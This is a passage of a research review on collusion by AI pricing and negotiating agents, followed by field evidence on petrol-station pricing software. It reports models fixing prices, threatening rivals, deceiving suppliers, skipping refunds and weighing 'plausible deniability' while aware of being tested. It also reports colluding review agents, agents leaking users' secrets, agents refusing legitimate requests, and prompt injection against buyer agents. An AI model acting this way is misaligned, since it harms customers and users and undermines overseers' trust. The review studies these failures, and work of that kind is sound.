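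The September result in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) is encouraging but rests on only four games. If these three models colluded in half of all games, the chance of seeing no collusion in four games would be about 6%. If they colluded in three games out of ten, the chance would be about 24%. So the newest models probably don't collude as regularly as Opus 5 did, but they may still do it sometimes.

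Training seems to account for part of the variation. Anderson (2026) reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Anthropic traced Claude's behaviour in the Arena to two kinds of training, one specific to business and one meant to make the model resist hostile agents. According to Anderson, Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs no longer found deception in that model, but it still found price fixing, though less often, so Anderson's statement that the behaviour disappeared is too strong. If Anthropic's explanation is right, a developer can make an agent more collusive by trying to make it harder to exploit, even without rewarding collusion directly.

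None of these competitions measures the effect of communication itself, which would require comparing markets that differ only in how much the sellers can communicate. *Bertrand_AI* (Jun Yeong Lee, 2026), a dataset published in May 2026, has this design. It repeats an earlier experiment on human sellers, using language models instead, with six conditions that differ in how often the three sellers in a market can chat. In half of the markets, the sellers were one each of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in the other half all three were Gemini 2.5 Flash. The dataset covers 240 groups that each played 30 rounds, and it includes the chat messages and the agent's one-sentence reason for every price.

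The dataset's description contains no price results, so it does not yet settle anything. It also gives the run dates as March and April 2025, before Claude Sonnet 4.6 existed. The year is probably a typo for 2026, but anyone using the data would need to confirm this. The design also lacks markets made up only of Claude or only of GPT-4o, so a difference between the two halves could come from mixing the models or from having fewer Gemini agents.

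### Keeping and breaking agreements

The first cartel of the July competition shows why a promise is not enough to keep prices high. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost $1.50 wholesale, for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Customers in the Arena nearly always buy the cheapest option. If three machines share the sales at $2.15, each earns 65 cents on a third of them, while a machine that undercuts by a cent earns 64 cents on nearly all of them. Sol could therefore almost triple its profit until the others responded.

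According to Inc. Russia, Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it also charged $2.14. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement, although Sol had broken it first. The management accepted such complaints but never acted on them. Over the six games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two, and Kimi K3 broke one.

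Customers can still pay high prices when agents cheat each other. After both cuts, Sol and Opus 5 were charging one cent less than the agreed minimum, which was still 43% more than the wholesale price. If agents in a cartel undercut each other by only a cent at a time, prices can stay high for quite a while.

Other agreements lasted longer. In one run, Opus 4.8 raised its prices for core drinks by about 34% after agreeing to collude, and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It also used messages to enforce agreements, telling one rival that it and another seller had much deeper reserves and would outlast the rival in a price war, then asking the rival to restore its prices. Opus 5 combined similar threats with offers of wholesale discounts to rivals if they charged the retail prices it wanted. Unlike Q-learners, whose punishments become visible only after someone has cut a price,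 these agents could describe theirs in advance.

### Accepting an unfair advantage

In all these experiments, agents were given a communication channel. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether agents would choose to acquire one. Agents in four-player games were offered a secret tool to share with one partner, either a private message channel or a strategic hint that only the pair would see. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. An agent could decline without penalty, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also accepted.

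Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused, but their refusal depended on the wording. The table shows how often some of the models accepted the secret channel.

| Model | Offer calls the tool unfair | Neutral wording | Offer raises ethical concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
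| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The neutral wording still made clear that the channel was private and exclusive, but did not mention unfairness. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the offer under neutral wording but refused it when the wording called it unfair. In a real market, a software vendor or anyone else offering such a tool has no reason to call it unfair. An explicit ethical warning worked well on the larger models and poorly on several of the small ones.

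Claude also refused every fair tool, including ones that all players would have had on equal terms, which Qwen2.5-72B always accepted. Claude's refusals are therefore less principled than they look. Under neutral wording, the two models accepted harmless tools at most 37% of the time and collusive ones between 49% and 100% of the time, so neither was simply accepting every tool.

The goal in the prompt affected how some models behaved. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret hint fell from 100% to 14%, though it still accepted the channel every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash and all eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) behaved as before.

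GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost always offered to share the hint with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused every time, so only 3% and 5% of their offers, respectively, led to a working alliance. A firm whose agent refuses can therefore block a cartel, but only if the other firms won't form one without it. In a pricing market they would often have to include it, because a seller outside the cartel can undercut the cartel's prices.

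Once the tools worked, the partners used them against the other players. In one game, Liar's Bar, players bluff about their cards and can challenge each other's claims. Partners with a secret channel challenged 31% of claims, down from 98%, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. In about three quarters of their messages, they promised not to challenge each other. However, Zeng and Rudzicz tested actual play only with small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and neither game has customers or prices.

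### Role-play and recognising a test

An agent that forms a cartel in a simulation might do the same in a real shop, or it might be playing a ruthless trader because it thinks it is in a game. Liar's Bar is a game about deception, so accepting a secret alliance there could seem like good play. The auction prompt told agents that they were purely an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks, which an agent could read as permission to leave legal compliance to others. Acceptance can also depend on who makes the offer. When Zeng and Rudzicz stopped attributing the secret channel to the game's designer, GPT-4.1's acceptance fell from 100% to 52% and that of the small Qwen2.5-7B fell to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 accepted almost as often as before.

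Agents in the vending-machine simulations often realised they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". The philosopher Henry Shevlin, quoted in Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), thinks today's models generally have a good grasp of when someone is training or testing them. He also thinks released models are harder to provoke into scheming, because developers train them further before release.

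Knowing that it is in a simulation can lead an agent either to collude or to refuse. Opus 4.8 once went along with a cartel because it judged that the simulation allowed price coordination, and another time declined one because collusion was "probably against the rules". In both cases it seems to have considered what it could get away with. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had refused to collude on the grounds that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

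Fable 5 lied to suppliers and fixed prices, but refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. A belief that nothing in a simulation matters also doesn't explain why it broke some rules and not others. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoided whatever would be easy to detect, and Fable 5's own reasoning gives this some support. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". The three models that formed no cartels in September all deceived their suppliers, so we can't explain the lack of cartels by supposing that they were on their best behaviour for a test.

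Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, concedes that the models knew about the simulation and that the results are closer to anecdotes than to a reliable comparison. But he argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, while nobody has shown that current models can. A model that colludes only in simulations is harmless to customers only if it never mistakes a real shop for a simulated one, and a language model receives both as text. Agents have also cooperated without authorisation outside simulations. Anderson describes how OpenAI agents cooperated in a real attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, though all of them belonged to one developer.

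An experiment could distinguish between these explanations better than the agents' stated reasons do. Researchers would run the same market with and without signs that it is artificial, and with and without an instruction to maximise profit, then compare the prices customers pay. If cartels became rarer as the market looked more real, the simulations would be overstating the danger. Otherwise, role-play would be a weak explanation for the cartels.

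## Agents that buy and negotiate for a user

A customer who has an agent shop for her can lose money even if the stores compete fiercely, because the agent may agree to a bad deal.

### Four causes of a bad deal

Suppose a user tells her agent to buy a drill for at most 120 dollars. The agent pays one hardware store 110 dollars, although another store would have sold it the same drill for 90. At least four things could have gone wrong, and her receipt would look the same in each case.

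Her agent may be bad at bargaining. Its developer may earn a commission from the first store and have told the agent to prefer it. The store's agent may have tricked hers, for instance by claiming that this was the last drill in town. Or the two agents may have cooperated, which is the only one of these cases that counts as collusion against her. Her agent would then have known that 110 was too much and accepted it anyway, to help the store's agent or in the hope of a favour later.

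To tell these causes apart, one can change one thing at a time and see what the buyer's agent does.

| Possible cause | What to change | What to expect if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Weak bargaining | Replace the store's agent with a fixed script that makes the same offers | The buyer's agent overpays just as much |
| Steering by the developer | Move the commission to the other store | The purchase moves too |
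| Manipulation | Tell the buyer's agent which of the store's claims are false | It bargains harder |
| Cooperation | Tell the buyer's agent that the store's agent gains nothing from a sale | It bargains harder, though the offers and claims are the same |

Manipulation and cooperation are the hardest to tell apart because both can work through messages. Correcting a false claim should help an agent that believed it but make no difference to one that already knew the price was bad.

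### Stronger and weaker agents in a market for real goods

The best evidence on weak bargaining comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee got a $100 budget and a Claude agent, which haggled with the other agents on Slack without consulting the employee. The employees exchanged the goods from one run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

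Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference is more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

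Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers an average of $24.18, while Opus buyers paid them $18.63. The estimated difference for the same item is $2.45, less than half of this $5.55 gap, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the agents bought.

Participants barely noticed which model had represented them. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. These similar averages may not mean the deals were equally fair. If the ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, a strong agent would push ratings toward one end when it bought and toward the other when it sold, and the average would stay near 4.

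Another survey question avoids this problem. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred the same model, so the survey could easily have missed a modest preference. These people also saw their results from all four markets side by side, while an ordinary customer would see only one, which makes a bad deal harder to recognise.

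Telling agents to bargain aggressively didn't help either. They did not pay significantly less as buyers, and they sold for more mainly because their owners had set higher asking prices.

Every agent in the experiment was a Claude model, and at least one pair seemed to respond warmly to this. An agent whose owner had let it buy itself a small gift offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, and the seller's agent expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude". Such friendliness could cost an owner money if it made an agent haggle less, but one sale isn't enough to show that it did.

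### Choosing among many sellers

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market in which the buyer's agent also has to find a seller. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's gain from a purchase is

$$U = V F - P$$

where P is the price and V is what it is worth to her to get everything she asked for. F is 1 if the purchase meets all her requirements and 0 otherwise. V is twice the average price of the items, so a customer who wants $12 tacos and a car park gains $12 if she gets both at the average price. If there is no car park, she loses whatever she paid.

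When the agents received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and even worse with longer lists of results. Going from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also favored whichever business answered first. They accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and almost never the third. An outsider who saw an agent buy from the same fast-responding store every day might suspect an arrangement between the two, but changing the order of the offers would show that the agent was choosing whichever came first.

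Bansal and colleagues tested manipulation by changing how a business described itself. The business might cite fake awards or invented reviews, warn of food poisoning at its competitors, or include text disguised as instructions to the buyer's agent (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the manipulative business when it used prompt injection. Comparison with an honest description of the same business shows that the manipulation was the cause.

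The paper attributes customers' losses to agents' mistakes rather than misaligned incentives. This is reasonable for a simulation in which the buyers' agents were told to maximise the customer's gain and received no commissions. But the experiment had no condition that could show whether agents were doing each other favours.

### Bargaining between models from different developers

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba bargain over cars, electronics and property. The buyer's agent knew its user's budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. When DeepSeek-R1 was the seller, three weaker models paid 1–2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did as the buyer. The gap was much larger between sellers, with GPT-3.5 selling for 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 to the same buyer. These figures compare 39 negotiations that every pairing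 completed. The average price was about $1.4 million, so the figures mostly describe expensive property.

Some buyers' agents also made mistakes that look like disloyalty. Their instructions said not to reveal the budget unless necessary, but many revealed it when the seller asked. The seller then raised its price towards that figure, and some buyers' agents agreed to pay more than the listed retail price. Agents with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, partly because an agent whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount.

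*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studied deals between businesses. A supplier's agent and a retailer's agent negotiated a quantity and a total payment, and could exchange messages for up to ten rounds. Each unit cost the supplier 30 and sold in the shop for 60, and only the retailer knew whether demand was high or low. All 1,440 negotiations between models from different developers ended in a deal. The next table, compiled from the study's results, shows the buyer's share of the joint profit (the buyer here is the retailer).

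| Buyer's agent | Seller runs GPT-5.2 | Seller runs Gemini 3 Pro | Seller runs Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 61% | 91% |

Liang and Xu describe Gemini as the strongest model in deals between models from different developers, but facing Qwen, a very soft seller, raised its average as a buyer. Against any given seller, a Qwen buyer did better than a Gemini buyer.

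No pair of models stands out in the table, as a pair that went easy on each other should. Adding a fixed score for the buyer's model to a fixed score for the seller's model reproduces every entry to within 3 percentage points. This is decent evidence against special treatment between particular models, at least in this game, but it doesn't rule out a model that accommodates every seller. GPT-5.2 got the smallest share as a buyer whichever model was selling, yet it was a tough seller, so general weakness at bargaining doesn't explain its results. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, with buyers doing well whether it represented them or the seller.

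Agents also tended to split the profit more evenly than theory predicts, which helps whichever side is weaker. When delay costs the seller much more than the buyer, the buyer is predicted to get about 91% of the profit, but buyers got only 71% when each model bargained with a copy of itself. When delay was more costly for the buyer, buyers got 40% instead of the predicted 13%. A user buying from the stronger position might therefore mistake this tendency for her agent siding with the seller.

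Messages also affected the results. When two GPT-5-mini agents could exchange only numbers, the buyer's share rose from 42% to 51%. The messages had been costing the buyer money, either because the seller's agent was persuasive or because the buyer's agent conceded too easily. With some of Google's models, removing the messages helped sellers instead.

### Agents that help whoever is talking

Developers train language models to help the person they are talking to. An agent that negotiates for a user spends much of its time talking to the other side, so it may oblige the other side as well.

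*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models in conversations where someone presses the agent for secrets or concessions. In one example, a user selling a car tells her agent to keep her minimum price secret. When the buyer asks for it, the agent says she would go as low as $12,000. Nine of the models failed their users in at most about 20% of trials. Three failed in more than half, but mostly by refusing legitimate requests from their own users. The remedies Li and Shi tried reduced one kind of failure but increased the other. According to *Loyal Agents* (2026), the more recent GPT-5.5 also disclosed a user's budget while negotiating a rental.

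These failures help the other side at the user's expense, as collusion would. But an agent that reveals a secret to anyone who asks has no particular understanding with the other side's agent. Better training or a stricter prompt might stop the leaks but would not necessarily stop an agent from deliberately cooperating with the other side.

### Testing for real cooperation

No published study appears to show a buyer's agent knowingly giving up its user's money to benefit the seller's agent. The closest result, from *Sticky Collusion* (2026), concerns agents that check each other's work. Agents that had colluded before broke the rules by accepting a partner's work in 50 of 60 cases, compared with 5 of 60 for agents without that history.

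*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that models from the same family close deals more often than models from different families, with GPT-4o-mini as an exception. Mutual goodwill could explain this, but so could similar ideas of a reasonable price. A higher rate of agreement also need not leave either principal worse off.

A direct test could reuse the example of the drill, which is worth 120 to the customer and costs 90 at a second store. Researchers would let a buyer's agent and a seller's agent from different developers bargain freely, and save the conversations. They would then restart the buyer's agent from the same points in those conversations, keeping the store's offers and messages identical and changing only what the buyer's agent is told about the other side.

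| Condition | What the buyer's agent knows about the other side |
|---|---|
| Script | A fixed program is making the offers |
| Human | A salesperson earns a bonus for each sale |
| Agent without a stake | An AI agent gets the same evaluation whether or not it makes the sale |
| Agent with a stake | An AI agent gets a better evaluation if it makes the sale |
| Repeated dealing | As above, and the two agents will meet again tomorrow, for other customers and with their roles reversed |

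The main outcome would be how much more the buyer's agent is willing to pay than in the script condition. Skill, commissions and sales talk stay the same across conditions, so they couldn't explain a gap. If the agent paid more only when the other agent had a stake, it would be spending the customer's money to help that agent. If it paid just as much extra to help the salesperson, it would favour sellers in general. An increase that appeared only with repeated dealing would suggest an exchange of favours, the nearest equivalent to rival sellers keeping prices high because they expect to meet again. Full negotiations under the same five conditions would then show whether these differences affect the final price.

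Researchers should also record what the agent does besides paying. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) counts how often an agent exceeds its user's limit, acts without authority, reveals secrets or misreports an offer to the user. Misreported offers would be especially informative here, because an agent that hides the 90-dollar offer from its customer has probably recognized that it failed to serve her interests.

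The experiment would be affordable. If the amounts vary by about 10 dollars from one negotiation to the next, around 400 negotiations per condition would usually be enough to detect an average difference of 2 dollars, and Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations. A harder problem is that telling an agent about the other agent's evaluation may suggest that it should care about that evaluation, so researchers would need to try several wordings.

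### What a provider owes the user

Companies already use agents like these, though often with a person on the other side. Liang and Xu report that Walmart has agents negotiate smaller contracts with thousands of suppliers. Li and Shi mention a Google service that phones small businesses to ask about prices. They also mention Pine AI, Li's own company, whose agent disputes bills by phone.

Some companies that provide consumer agents have an interest in what the user buys. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) discusses Amazon's Buy for Me, which buys from other websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app, and its successor, Alexa for Shopping. Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs its own products against alternatives, or whether advertising affects the recommendations. Amazon has an incentive to steer customers, but that does not prove it does so. *AI Agents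 and the Law* (2025) argues that a platform breaches the duty of loyalty in agency law if it secretly instructs its agent to favour certain sellers, even when the user gets her item within budget.

Genasci Smith and colleagues want American law to impose such a duty on companies that develop or deploy consumer agents. These companies currently don't have to disclose conflicts of interest. A bill by Senator Mark Warner, still a discussion draft as of August 2026, would prohibit agents from benefiting themselves in ways that harm the user.

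General consumer law in Britain already applies to personal agents. Meta launched its agent, Muse, there on 24 November 2026, and the Competition and Markets Authority, or CMA (2026), said that day that similar products would probably follow within months. Under the law, a provider must treat customers fairly and in good faith, explain the agent's risks and limits, and let users easily control what it can access and what it can do without asking. Its terms must be fair and match its marketing. Meta changed its terms after talks with the CMA, which is still reviewing how Muse works in practice.

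The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) says a firm is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A service that uses an agent to find the cheapest deals should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to impose them without first going to court, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

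These rules fit some causes of a bad deal better than others. A hidden commission is the clearest breach. Weak bargaining is probably lawful as long as the provider doesn't oversell the agent. If a store's agent lies about stock, the store is responsible, though the buyer's provider must also act on risks it knows about. If two agents had learned to do each other favours, the provider could hardly defend itself by saying that nobody programmed them to. A customer would struggle to detect such favours from one receipt, but a provider can compare thousands of deals to check whether its agent pays some sellers more than it needs to.

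## Price data from markets that use pricing software

Firms rarely disclose how they set prices, so in most field studies researchers start by guessing from the prices which sellers use pricing software and when they began using it.

### Finding the adopters

The most detailed study of this kind, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), examined how German petrol stations' margins changed after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. There is no public list of the stations that bought the software. But since 2013 every German station has had to report each price change to a public authority within minutes, so the study could use the complete price history of 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018.

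In a draft circulated before publication, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) tracked how often each station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival's change. For each measure, they tested every week as a possible turning point and picked the one where behaviour before and after differed most clearly. They counted a station as an adopter of pricing software if at least two of its turning points fell within four weeks of each other.

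This gave 3,323 adopters, about 21% of all stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) reports that the version the journal accepted uses four measures, including reactions to oil prices and local weather, and also finds that about 20% of stations adopted.

Some of these adopters are probably false positives. If every station had one turning point in each of the three measures, at random dates over the three years, about 15% would have two within four weeks of each other. The timing is better evidence of a real change, because over half of the adoption dates fell in the spring and summer of 2017. But the changes in behaviour were modest. Stations with a turning point in the number of daily price changes went from six to nine, and those with one in reaction time went from responding to a rival in 64 minutes to responding in 54. A head office that told its staff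 to watch competitors more closely might have produced the same pattern.

Adopters were also in denser areas and had more competitors than other stations in 2016, before they adopted. Other differences are harder to observe. A well-managed station might both buy software and earn higher margins, while another might buy it because a price war was hurting its profits. When Assad and colleagues compared stations without correcting for such hidden differences, they found a negligible effect of adoption on margins.

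They corrected for them with an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a station adopts but should not otherwise affect its margin. Their instrument was the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted, since a head office can subsidise equipment and train staff without knowing much about conditions at any one station. When this share was 10 percentage points higher, a station was about 6.5 points more likely to have adopted.

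This works only if the brand affects margins solely through the software. If a brand bought software in 2017 and also decided to compete less on price, the estimate would include the effects of both. Assad and colleagues also tried using the quality of local broadband as the instrument instead, since the software needs a good connection, and got similar but somewhat larger effects. This check covers individual stations but not the comparison between pairs of rivals, which matters most for collusion.

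Random errors in labelling which stations adopted pricing software would make Assad and colleagues' instrumental-variable estimates too large. They expect missed adopters to bias their estimates towards zero, which is true of a simple comparison without an instrument. If a tenth of adopters and a tenth of non-adopters were mislabelled, the instrumental-variable estimate would be 25% too high, though it would still have the right sign.

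### What happened to petrol margins

The margin is the retail price minus taxes and the regional wholesale price, and averaged 8.3 cents per litre. The table shows how it changed after adoption. The figures for the later version come from the journal's abstract and from Clark and Ershov's summary.

| Situation | January 2021 draft | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| All adopters | +9% | about +15% |
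| Only station in its postcode | no clear change | no increase |
| Some but not all local stations adopt | no change | no increase |
| All local stations adopt | +38% (two-station markets) | almost +40% (two- and three-station markets) |

MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the notice for a talk Ershov gave after the paper came out, puts the last figure at 30%. In the draft, prices rose by 4 cents per litre when both stations adopted the software, adding 2 euros to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

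Stations without local competitors are a useful comparison because they can't collude with anyone nearby. If the software raised margins only by predicting demand better, it should have raised theirs too. The draft's estimate of their gain is 0.3 cents with a standard error of 0.5, which is too imprecise to rule out either no gain or the 0.9 cents that stations with competitors gained.

The comparison between one adopter and two is more convincing, but it uses few markets. Both stations adopted the software in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 postcodes with two stations. In about 30 of these, both seemed to adopt in the same month, but one might only have been reacting to the other. Assad and colleagues got about the same result without those 30, but that left only 69 markets. The later version adds markets with three stations.

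A single adopter may have made no difference because its human rival undercut it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people chose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. Many did, but there was only limited evidence that this made the market more collusive. Participants repeatedly overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices, which discouraged others from adopting it.

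The German increase is similar in size to those researchers have found when petrol stations coordinate, and increases of that size aren't specific to software. In UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, the economist David Byrne describes an Australian market where a small group of stations came to raise prices first and the rest followed over several days. He estimates that changes in the pricing cycle raised margins by roughly 30%.

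### The one-year delay

When both stations in a market adopted pricing software, margins did not start to rise until about a year later. Assad and colleagues read this delay as a sign that the algorithms were learning to collude, since Q-learners in simulations also take a long time to learn that price cuts lead to punishment. Stations also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive station became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

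A rule that matches rivals' prices can have a similar effect without any learning. In 2015, Shell promised loyalty-card holders that each of its German stations would match the lowest price among the ten nearest stations within 30 minutes. Two earlier studies found that average petrol prices rose very soon afterwards, presumably because rivals saw less to gain from undercutting Shell. Assad and colleagues' main results hold without Shell stations, so this promise does not explain them. The Shell case also makes the delay more interesting, because a matching rule built into the software should have raised margins within weeks.

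So someone or something was probably adapting during that year, though not necessarily the algorithm. Managers may have taken time to trust the software and stop overriding it, although one vendor claims that 80–90% of station owners don't interfere with it. Managers may also have noticed that price cuts no longer won them customers, or the vendor may have updated its product.

The delay could also come partly from which markets the data cover. The data end in December 2018, so a pair of stations that finished adopting the software in the summer of 2017 has only about six months of data after its first year, and a pair that finished in 2018 has none. The late increase therefore comes from the earliest adopters, which may have been unusual.

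If the algorithms did learn, they can't have learned the way the simulated Q-learners did. A station that changes its price nine times a day makes about 3,300 changes in a year, far fewer than the 850,000 periods that Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners typically needed. Vendors say they first train their software on historical data, which would give it a head start. A vendor could also pool data from many stations. All 3,323 adopters together would make 850,000 price changes in about four weeks, but then the stations' agents would no longer be learning separately.

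### High prices from fast reactions

Prices can also rise because one seller reacts faster than another. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows this with a model based on the behaviour of online retailers. The paper's data contain more than three million hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine at five large retailers. Each retailer changed its prices at regular intervals, but the interval differed between retailers, and the faster ones appeared to use automatic rules that responded to rivals' prices.

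Suppose that in the standard test market with two sellers, one store sets its price once a week, while the other checks every hour and charges whatever is most profitable given its rival's price. The slow store knows that if it cuts its price, the fast store will quickly follow, so a cut wins it few customers. It therefore does best by charging about 1.65, as a patient seller would against a short-sighted one, and the fast store responds with 1.55.

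| | Slow store | Fast store |
|---|---|---|
| Price if both set prices at the same time | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Price if one reacts faster | 1.65 | 1.55 |
| Profit if both set prices at the same time | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Profit if one reacts faster | 0.237 | 0.300 |

The collusion index in this market is about 0.40, though neither store rewards or punishes the other. Brown and MacKay's own model, which is more general, also excludes punishment for past behaviour, yet simple pricing algorithms still raise prices in it. The algorithms also make mergers more harmful to customers and lead different sellers to charge different prices.

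*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and a co-author, 2022) treats such price increases as a different kind of harm from collusion. They come from features that large retailers such as Amazon and Walmart already use, and laws against collusion would not cover them because each firm is acting on its own.

Differences in speed don't explain the German results very well. In the two-store example, prices rise when only one store has fast software, whereas German margins rose only when every station in the market had adopted pricing software. The speed gap may have been too small to matter in Germany, where reaction times fell by only ten minutes. But the German pattern better fits an explanation that requires both stations to change their behaviour, such as mutual price matching or tacit collusion.

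### Rules that raise prices again

Many Amazon sellers use repricing software, which automatically changes their prices based on a rule. According to Lee, Musolff (2022) documents repricing patterns there that are consistent with tacit collusion. In these patterns, sellers undercut each other step by step until a rule resets one seller's price to a higher level, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose two sellers of the same drill each have a rule to charge one dollar less than the other but never less than 90 dollars. They take turns, with one seller adjusting its price each hour, and both prices soon settle at 90. Now one seller adds a rule that resets its price to 110 every midnight. It loses its sales for an hour, because the other is still at 90. The other seller's rule then raises its price to 109, and the two undercut each other for most of the day until they are back at 90. The lower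 of the two prices, which is what most customers pay, averages about 98 dollars over the day instead of 90.

The seller with the reset rule only needs to know, or guess, that when it raises its price, its rival's software will raise its price too. It doesn't need to send a message or punish anyone. A person can write this rule, so no program has to learn it. Price data from such a market can be good evidence that software helps sellers keep prices up, but not that autonomous agents would discover the strategy themselves.

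### Newer studies and language models

Pricing software doesn't necessarily raise prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) studies sellers who compete for advertising space as well as on price. If their algorithms learn to bid less against each other for advertising, the sellers' costs fall, and some of the saving can reach customers as lower prices. The model predicts that lower prices are more likely where customers face high search costs. The study's price data fit this prediction, since the relationship between algorithm use and prices becomes more negative as search costs rise.

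This study also has to infer who uses software, and it treats sellers whose prices move closely with their competitors' prices as probable users. But prices also move together when sellers face the same changes in costs or hold sales on the same days. Colluding sellers may well have similar prices whether or not they use software, so the index could partly measure the behaviour it is supposed to help explain.

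There is even less evidence on language models. In January 2026, Keppo and colleagues wrote that firms had started using them to set prices too recently to generate large-scale public data. That still seems broadly true, since the field studies Lee reviews in October 2026 all concern older kinds of software.

Researchers may also need new ways to detect language models. The German study looked partly for stations that began to change their prices more often, but in Lee's experiment, Gemini and Claude soon almost stopped changing their prices. A shop that switched to one of these models might therefore look as if it had stopped using pricing software.

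The German fuel market has also changed. A study by the research institute ZEW Mannheim and the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics compared prices at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after a new fuel-price regulation. Stations went from seven or eight price spikes a day to a single increase at midday, and petrol margins rose significantly. Anyone repeating the pricing-software study with newer data would have to separate the effect of the software from the effect of this rule.

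### Separate programs or one vendor

The German study cannot establish whether rival stations used different software. Harrington (2024) writes that stations in Germany widely adopted software from one Danish company, a2i Systems, and a German trade magazine reported in 2017 that the software was available there. But a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in the German market.

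This matters because a shared vendor could give both stations the same advice or use one station's data to set the other's price, which is similar to what plaintiffs allege about rental software. If the stations had different vendors, the results would be much stronger evidence that independent agents can learn to cooperate. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities conduct a census of petrol stations' pricing software. Researchers could then compare pairs of stations that share a vendor with pairs that don't, and would no longer have to infer adoption dates from price changes.

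Even with a census, it would be hard to tell what the programs had learned, because vendors publish few details. The description a2i published mentions a neural network that predicts outcomes from prices, sales, traffic and weather, but no deliberate experiments with prices. Assad and colleagues think it sounds closer to a program that adapts passively to its rivals than to a Q-learner. Theory predicts that such a program cannot learn to collude if it considers only immediate profit, but the description also suggests that a2i's program plans ahead over the day.

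The field evidence makes it fairly likely that pricing software has raised prices in some real markets, especially where all local competitors use it. This is much weaker evidence that separately developed agents learned to collude, because shared vendors, rules written by people and changes in brand policy could each explain at least part of the increase.

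## Enforcement cases and official inquiries

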